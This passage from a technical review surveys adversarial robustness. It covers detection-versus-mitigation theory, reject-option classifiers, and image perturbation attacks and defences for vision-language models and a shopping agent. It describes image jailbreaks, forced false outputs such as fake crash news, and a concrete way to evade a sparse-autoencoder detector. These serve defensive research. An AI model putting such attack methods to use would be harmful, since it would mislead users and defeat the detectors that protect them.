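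In defence by detection, the defender must flag the batch if f gets more than a small share e of it wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender also gives new answers, and must flag the batch unless these are mostly right. In both cases, the defender may only rarely flag a clean batch.

For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does, up to constant factors in the error rates. To turn a detector into a mitigation method, the defender repeats f's answers and keeps the detector's flag. To turn a mitigation method into a detector, the defender runs the method and flags the batch if the method does so or if its answers differ from f's on more than 4e of the inputs. On a clean batch, f and the method are each almost always wrong on at most 2e of the inputs, so their answers differ on at most 4e. If f is wrong on more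 than 7e of an adversarial batch and the method is wrong on at most 3e, their answers differ on more than 4e, and the defender flags the batch.

These conversions are fast and, unlike Tramèr's, don't require a limit on the perturbation. But they solve an easier problem, because mitigation may still end by flagging the input, whereas Tramèr's classifier has to label every input, including those the detector rejects. It needs the slow search only to label those rejected inputs. Whether a fast version of Tramèr's theorem is possible remains open, and Tramèr considers it implausible with this kind of search.

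The equivalence fails for generative tasks, where one input can have many correct outputs. Two correct outputs may differ completely, so a disagreement between f and the second method doesn't indicate an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that the equivalence can fail by constructing a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Each input in this task has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input of level k is itself an input of about level k + √k. A model trained on K examples can answer inputs up to about level K. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds each answer back in as the next input, until one is too hard for the model to answer. If K is 10,000, this takes about 200 rounds.

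The attacker then encrypts the hard input. Half of all ordinary inputs in the task are also encrypted, with a scheme that lets a model compute on them without decrypting them, so no efficient detector can tell the hard input from an ordinary one. But the attacker can use the model's answers to get only about √K levels beyond what the model can handle. The defender can therefore train on a number of fresh examples proportional to √K and answer the input correctly without recognising it as an attack.

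The proof relies on standard but strong cryptographic assumptions, and the task exists only for the proof. Gluch and Goldwasser motivate it with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a language model's restrictions. The theorem shows that detection can be impossible where mitigation works, but not that this is true of jailbreaks.

### Models trained to resist and to reject

Some defences combine adversarial training with a reject option, and the theorem leaves room for a real but limited gain from this. The best CIFAR-10 networks of 2021 had robust accuracies of about 66% at 8/255 and 79% at 4/255. A reject option could therefore have raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 13 points before the implied classifier at 4/255 beat the best one then known.

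David Stutz and others proposed one such defence in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019). Unlike ordinary adversarial training, their method trains a network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, until it gives all classes nearly the same probability. The system then rejects inputs that the network classifies with low confidence.

The aim is for the low confidence to carry over to perturbations not seen in training. Although the network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, it resisted larger ℓ∞ perturbations and attacks in the ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 norms better than networks given ordinary adversarial training, and it had higher accuracy on clean inputs. Stutz and others tested it much more thoroughly than most detectors have been tested, using seven attacks designed to maximise the network's confidence in a wrong label, with up to 5,000 steps and 50 restarts.

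This kind of gain is consistent with the theorem, which compares a detector and a classifier under the same norm. A network with a reject option can therefore do much better than an ordinary adversarially trained network outside the budget that both used in training. But if the gains under other norms are real, they imply that a slow classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at half of each budget.

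*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) criticises this method's use of confidence. Training adjusts the probability of the correct class, but in use the correct class is unknown, so the system can only use the probability of the class the network chose. The two differ whenever the network is wrong, which is when rejection matters most.

The paper's alternative is to train an extra output that estimates the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network gives its chosen class a probability above one half, every other class has less than one half, so knowing the correct class's probability would let a threshold of one half separate right from wrong answers perfectly. But this probability is hard to estimate without knowing the correct class, and an attacker can target the estimate too.

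*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) turned Tramèr's second construction into a working defence. The defence runs PGD around each input to look for a nearby point with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. PGD can miss such a point, so the defence loses the construction's guarantee, but the search is fast enough to use.

They searched within a quarter of the attacker's budget, or 2/255 when the attacker has 8/255. A smaller search radius means fewer clean images are rejected, but it gives less protection. With a perfect search, the system would accept a misclassified perturbed image only if the classifier also gave the wrong label to every point within 2/255 of it. One of those points is at most 6/255 from the clean image, so the system would be robust at 8/255 on every image that the classifier handles correctly up to 6/255. With the full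 radius of 4/255, the classifier would only need to be correct up to 4/255.

Palumbo and colleagues also let the defender retrain on the unlabeled test images before classifying them. The table gives their results for a small CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | none |
| With rejection | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| With rejection and retraining on test images | 73.9% | 20.8% |

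Both figures with rejection are below 79%, so they pass Tramèr's check, as Palumbo and colleagues point out for the higher one. But the 79% comes from a much larger network. A stricter comparison would use the small network's own robust accuracy at 4/255, which Palumbo and colleagues don't report. That accuracy could plausibly be near 63%.

A stronger reason to doubt the 63.4% is that another experiment in the same paper found only 45.8%, using the same kind of attack on what Palumbo and colleagues describe as the same model. They don't explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, rejection added only one percentage point to the network's robust accuracy.

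The 73.9% robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. The defender retrains the network with private random choices after the attack, so the attacker has to develop the attack on copies of the network. Robust accuracy was still 72.5% when the defender left the test images out of the retraining, so most of the improvement over 63.4% probably came from hiding the final network from the attacker.

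In all these figures, rejecting a perturbed image counts as a success, however small the perturbation. Adding rejection raised Palumbo and colleagues' robust accuracy on MNIST from 89.7% to 96.8%, but the system rejected 85.2% of its inputs. That rejection rate would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, therefore penalize each rejection. The penalty is highest for inputs with little or no perturbation, which the system should be able to label, and falls as the perturbation grows. They trained a network to give consistent predictions around each input and to reject inputs where the predictions change. On CIFAR-10, the network's total loss, including the penalties for rejection, was at least 7.3% lower than that of earlier methods, for several ways of setting the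 penalty and for attacks not used in training.

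## Perturbed images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and replies in text. An attacker can perturb the image to try to make the model write a particular sentence or, if it controls software, take a particular action, whereas an attack on a classifier can only change the label.

### From pixels to an answer

An image encoder turns the image's pixels into features, and a small projection module converts the features into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them with the prompt to produce the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so if a perturbation gives a picture of a tank the features of an ambulance, it gets no other information from the picture.

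Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the image encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested. Each attack took 50 gradient steps with a budget of 0.05, about 13 colour levels, and a separate language model judged the resulting descriptions. When the attack pushed the image's features away from those of the original, the meaning of the description changed at least 93% of the time on every model. When it pulled the features towards those of another, randomly chosen image, the description matched that image between 2% and 41% of the time, depending on the model.

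The 2% is not very reassuring, because longer attacks through the whole model are much stronger. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000-step attacks on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023. With a budget of only 2/255, they made the model output an exact sentence of their choice, such as false news of a stock-market crash, in all 150 attempts.

They also found evidence that the image encoder is the main weak point. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use different language models but the same CLIP image encoder. Perturbations computed on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 reduced LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5. (The score is CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions that people wrote and can exceed 100.) The same perturbed images had almost no effect when LLaVA used an adversarially trained encoder.

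### Fine-tuning the encoder with and without labels

A defender can therefore adversarially train only the encoder and put it back into the model. But the language model has learned to use the encoder's original features, so the training mustn't change them much.

The first method was TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and others published in 2023. CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ whose outputs can be compared directly. It scores an image x for class k by the cosine of the angle between φ(x) and ψ(t_k), where t_k is a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". TeCoA applies the usual min-max objective to these scores and minimises

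max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_k) ), with f_k = cos( φ(x + δ), ψ(t_k) ),

where y is the correct class. Only the image encoder changes. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) explains that adversarial training with plain class numbers breaks the match between images and text, which TeCoA tries to preserve by keeping the phrases in the loss. The original recipe was mild, with two PGD steps at 1/255. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), ten steps and a different optimiser later gave better results.

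Schlarmann and colleagues identified two problems with TeCoA. Its loss covers only the ImageNet classes, so training can badly distort the features of other images. The loss also depends on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector. Training could double that length without changing the loss, but LLaVA uses the vector at its full length and would receive unfamiliar input.

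Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. It minimises

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀ is the original encoder. The new features of the perturbed image have to stay close to the old features of the clean one, so the encoder becomes more robust and remains compatible with the language model. They also proved that this preserves the match with text. If the original vector has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, its cosine with any phrase changes by at most 2 × 0.5/10 = 0.1. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

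On two captioning and two question-answering tests, LLaVA with its original encoder averaged 76.2 on clean images and 1.0 under attack at 4/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, the averages were 55.2 and 24.0 for TeCoA and 65.0 and 26.3 for FARE, so FARE's advantage was mostly on clean images. Training FARE at 2/255 instead raised its clean average to 71.1 but lowered its average under attack to 20.1, the usual trade-off between clean performance and robustness.

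Both encoders also made it harder to use images as jailbreaks. With a perturbation of 16/255, the original LLaVA gave harmful answers to 24 of 40 prompts, up from 12 with no perturbation. With FARE, the number rose only from 13 to 15 at 16/255, but it reached 23 at 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that better attacks may get more harmful answers.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

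TeCoA and FARE adapted an already trained encoder using ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on about a billion captioned web images. In each batch, the attack perturbs the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them to the right ones. Training began with small images and two-step attacks at 4/255 and ended with larger images and four-step attacks at 8/255. It processed more than five billion images, counting repeats.

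They then added a second round of adversarial training while teaching LLaVA to follow instructions. The attack in this round is meant to make the language model predict the wrong next word. The table shows their results for captioning (CIDEr, on the COCO dataset) and question answering (accuracy in percent, on VQAv2).

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean / 4/255 / 8/255 | Questions: clean / 4/255 / 8/255 |
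|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 94.0 / 41.1 / 25.0 | 61.8 / 31.3 / 22.4 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, second round at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 |

ΔCLIP almost matches the original on clean captions and keeps most of its score at 4/255. However, both its network and its input images are larger than the others', so we can't tell from the table how much of the result is due to training and how much to size.

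Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They took an encoder the same size as CLIP's from the project that produced the 71.0% ImageNet classifier, and retrained FARE at the same image resolution. The table averages two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The stronger attack works against several correct answers instead of one and repeats the hardest cases at higher numerical precision.

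| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean / attack at 8/255 / stronger attack | Questions: clean / attack at 8/255 / stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 / 5.1 / 1.1 | 54.5 / 12.5 / 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 / 39.0 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 25.9 / 14.2 |
| Web-scale training | 96.1 / 64.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 32.5 / 25.9 |
| Web-scale training, second round | 92.1 / 65.3 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 34.0 / 30.2 |

At equal network size, web-scale training still gives more than three times FARE's caption score under the stronger attack. Training on captions seems to matter as well as scale, since two larger encoders from the same project that were further trained with ImageNet labels scored only 32.9 and 34.4. Even the best model loses more than half of its caption score under a perturbation of eight colour levels.

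Both teams found that the second round fails without a robust encoder. Wang and colleagues' model broke down completely when they tried it on ordinary CLIP. Malik and colleagues' clean caption score dropped from 100.3 to 54.8, and their scores under the stronger attack were zero. The language model apparently can't learn to correct features that an attacker can change almost at will.

R-Adapt is meant to recover clean accuracy with less compute than a web-scale training run. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that versions of R-Adapt keep 64% to 67% clean accuracy when CLIP classifies images, compared with 49% to 56% for fine-tuned encoders. A version that needs no training has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA but practically the same average robust accuracy (48.4% compared with 48.2%).

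### A detector that uses sparse features

A defender who can't replace the encoder can try to detect perturbed images instead. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes SAEgis, a detector that uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that represents the numbers in one layer of a model as a combination of a few features from a long list, then reconstructs the numbers from those features. In SAEgis, the list has 32,768 features, and at most 64 are active for each region of the image. The autoencoder learned from 500,000 samples without adversarial training, while the vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) stayed fixed.

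1. **Feature selection.** The designers run 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model. For each image, a feature's score is its peak activation times log(1 + the number of regions where it is active). They keep the 256 features whose average score rises most under attack.
2. **Threshold.** They count how many of these features are active per region, on average, in each of 100 other clean images. The cut-off is the value that only 2% of these images exceed.
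3. **Detection.** The detector flags any new image above the cut-off. The best version averages the counts from three layers: two in the encoder, and one in the projection module.

The tests used two collections of everyday pictures and one of medical images, with 100 clean and 100 adversarial images from each. When the images used to select features came from the same collection and attack as the test images, the three-layer version caught 97.0% of adversarial images on average. With features selected using an older attack, SSA-CWA, it still caught 90% to 99% of the images from two newer ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The projection layer alone caught as few as 28%, so the averaging matters. But the two newer attacks activate nearly the same features, so these results are closer to a test on one unseen attack than on two.

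The 2% false-positive rate didn't carry over to new kinds of image. Using features and a threshold taken from medical images, the detector caught every FOA-Attack image in one collection of everyday pictures, but its precision was 81.9%. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, that precision means it also flagged 22 of the 100 clean ones. The threshold was already unreliable, because a 2% cut-off based on 100 clean images depends on only about two of them.

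The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could simply add the activation strengths of the 256 features to the loss and reduce them while changing the answer. The attack would use strengths because the count of active features has no useful gradient, as each feature is either active or not. Until someone tries this attack, the detection rates apply only to attacks that don't account for the detector.

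### A detector that uses the response profile

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, did test an informed attacker. Their detector compares each image with 70 general phrases in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. CLIP gives a similarity score for every phrase, and the detector condenses the 70 scores into 43 numbers:

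- 28 describe the seven groups, with four for each: the total of the positive scores, the average, the spread and the highest score.
- Two measure whether one group dominates.
- Eight measure how the scores vary among phrases with similar meanings. If an image scores high for one phrase and low for a near-synonym, something may be wrong.
- Two are squared Mahalanobis distances from the scores of clean images, for the two strongest groups.
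- Two measure how much the response changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast.
- The last is the length of the image's feature vector.

A small network trained on clean and adversarial images turns these numbers into a suspicion score. CLIP itself stays fixed.

The tests covered three datasets, three encoders and five attacks. The ℓ∞ attacks could change each colour value by at most about 8 or 10 levels. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC was between 91.0% and nearly 100%. When it was trained only on PGD, its AUROC was between 90.1% and 99.8% on the other four attacks, which included a "flow" attack that bends the image instead of adding noise. With one encoder, the detector caught 92.85% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 5%.

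Of the additions to the group statistics, the response to small image changes was the most useful, raising the detection rate from 74% to 88%. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that adversarial images react unusually to noise. But the detector didn't always beat simpler methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, CLIP's confidence in its own answer gave a higher AUROC than the detector for four of the five attacks with the same encoder. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, confidence did much worse.

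When the attack also targeted the detector, the average AUROC over three attacks was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, compared with about 99% for ordinary attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe this as substantial remaining performance, and four older detectors scored lower, at 65% to 75%, under the same protocol. The detector is still weak as an alarm, although they give no detection rate for this test. If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 79.3% corresponds to catching about 31% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The same formula gives 93% for the ordinary PGD test, close to the measured 92.85%.

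Even 31% may be too high, because the paper doesn't explain how the attack balanced fooling CLIP against evading the detector.

### Purification for agents that read web pages

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, from November 2026, studied attacks on an online shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent saw a page with five products and had to choose the one the user asked for. The attacker perturbed the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. The noise was visible, but people could still recognise the products. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

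The study compared simple filters with diffusion purifiers. "Divide-and-Conquer" purifiers add more noise to the areas the model attends to most. DC-4 is a fast version with four denoising steps, and DC-4+ adds more noise to the rest of the page. Both attackers in the table know the agent's model, but only the aware attacker also knows the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, aware attacker |
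|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, same noise level everywhere | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression gave almost no protection against the aware attack. DC-4 lost 30 points but still did far better than the simple filters, and DC-4+ lost only about eight. Some of these losses may come from the attack being longer, not from the attacker knowing the defence, because the aware attack started from the unaware attacker's perturbation and continued for 60 steps.

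The 80.8% for DC-4+ is promising but uncertain. With 60 pages, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 90%, and the study presents all the results for aware attackers as upper bounds. The study also tried a longer attack, but not on DC-4+.

Purifying a web page can also make its text unreadable, because diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, such as 256 × 256 pixels, and the page may be shrunk to fit. This problem rarely matters for classifiers. In a test of questions about text in photographs, a purifier that shrank the image lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Working on full-size tiles and taking a majority vote over 20 purified copies reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but at about 1.4 seconds per copy, the vote takes nearly half a minute per image.

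The noise can be confined to a small part of the image. An attack that could change only the strokes of the letters, by at most 8/255, succeeded on 64% of 50 photographs. Perturbing an equal area away from the text succeeded on only one of 21.

### How the evidence compares with that for classifiers

As with classifiers, simple filters and detectors work well against attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, but lose much of their effect against attacks that take it into account. Adversarial training remains more effective, but somewhat reduces performance on clean images. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to an image before LLaVA processes it raises the cosine similarity between adversarial and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71. This restored much of the lost performance, even when the attack averaged over random noise, but they acknowledge that the gains don't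 extend to a fully informed white-box attacker.

The evidence for vision-language models is thinner than for image classifiers, partly because researchers have no shared test comparable to AutoAttack and RobustBench. Published COCO caption scores for LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 are 40.9, 52.8 and 67.2, all at an attack budget of 4/255. The papers reporting these scores used different images, resolutions and attacks, so the scores can't be compared across papers.

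Results for targeted attacks conflict more seriously. Wang and colleagues made the FARE version produce a chosen sentence in only one of 60 attempts at 8/255, but in 39 of 60 at 16/255. Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeed at 8/255. They ran 10,000 steps instead of 5,000 and used different target sentences and a retrained encoder, any of which could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' most robust model produced the chosen sentence in two of 60 attempts at 16/255, but it hasn't been tested against the longer attack.

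Nearly all the results for robust encoders also come from LLaVA-1.5, which is small and old by current standards. Larger, newer models can be vulnerable too. The SAEgis paper cites *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* (2026), which reports success rates near 100% for transferred perturbations on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Outside researchers can't compute gradients through such commercial models, so only the companies that own them can run the white-box attacks needed to measure their robust accuracy properly.
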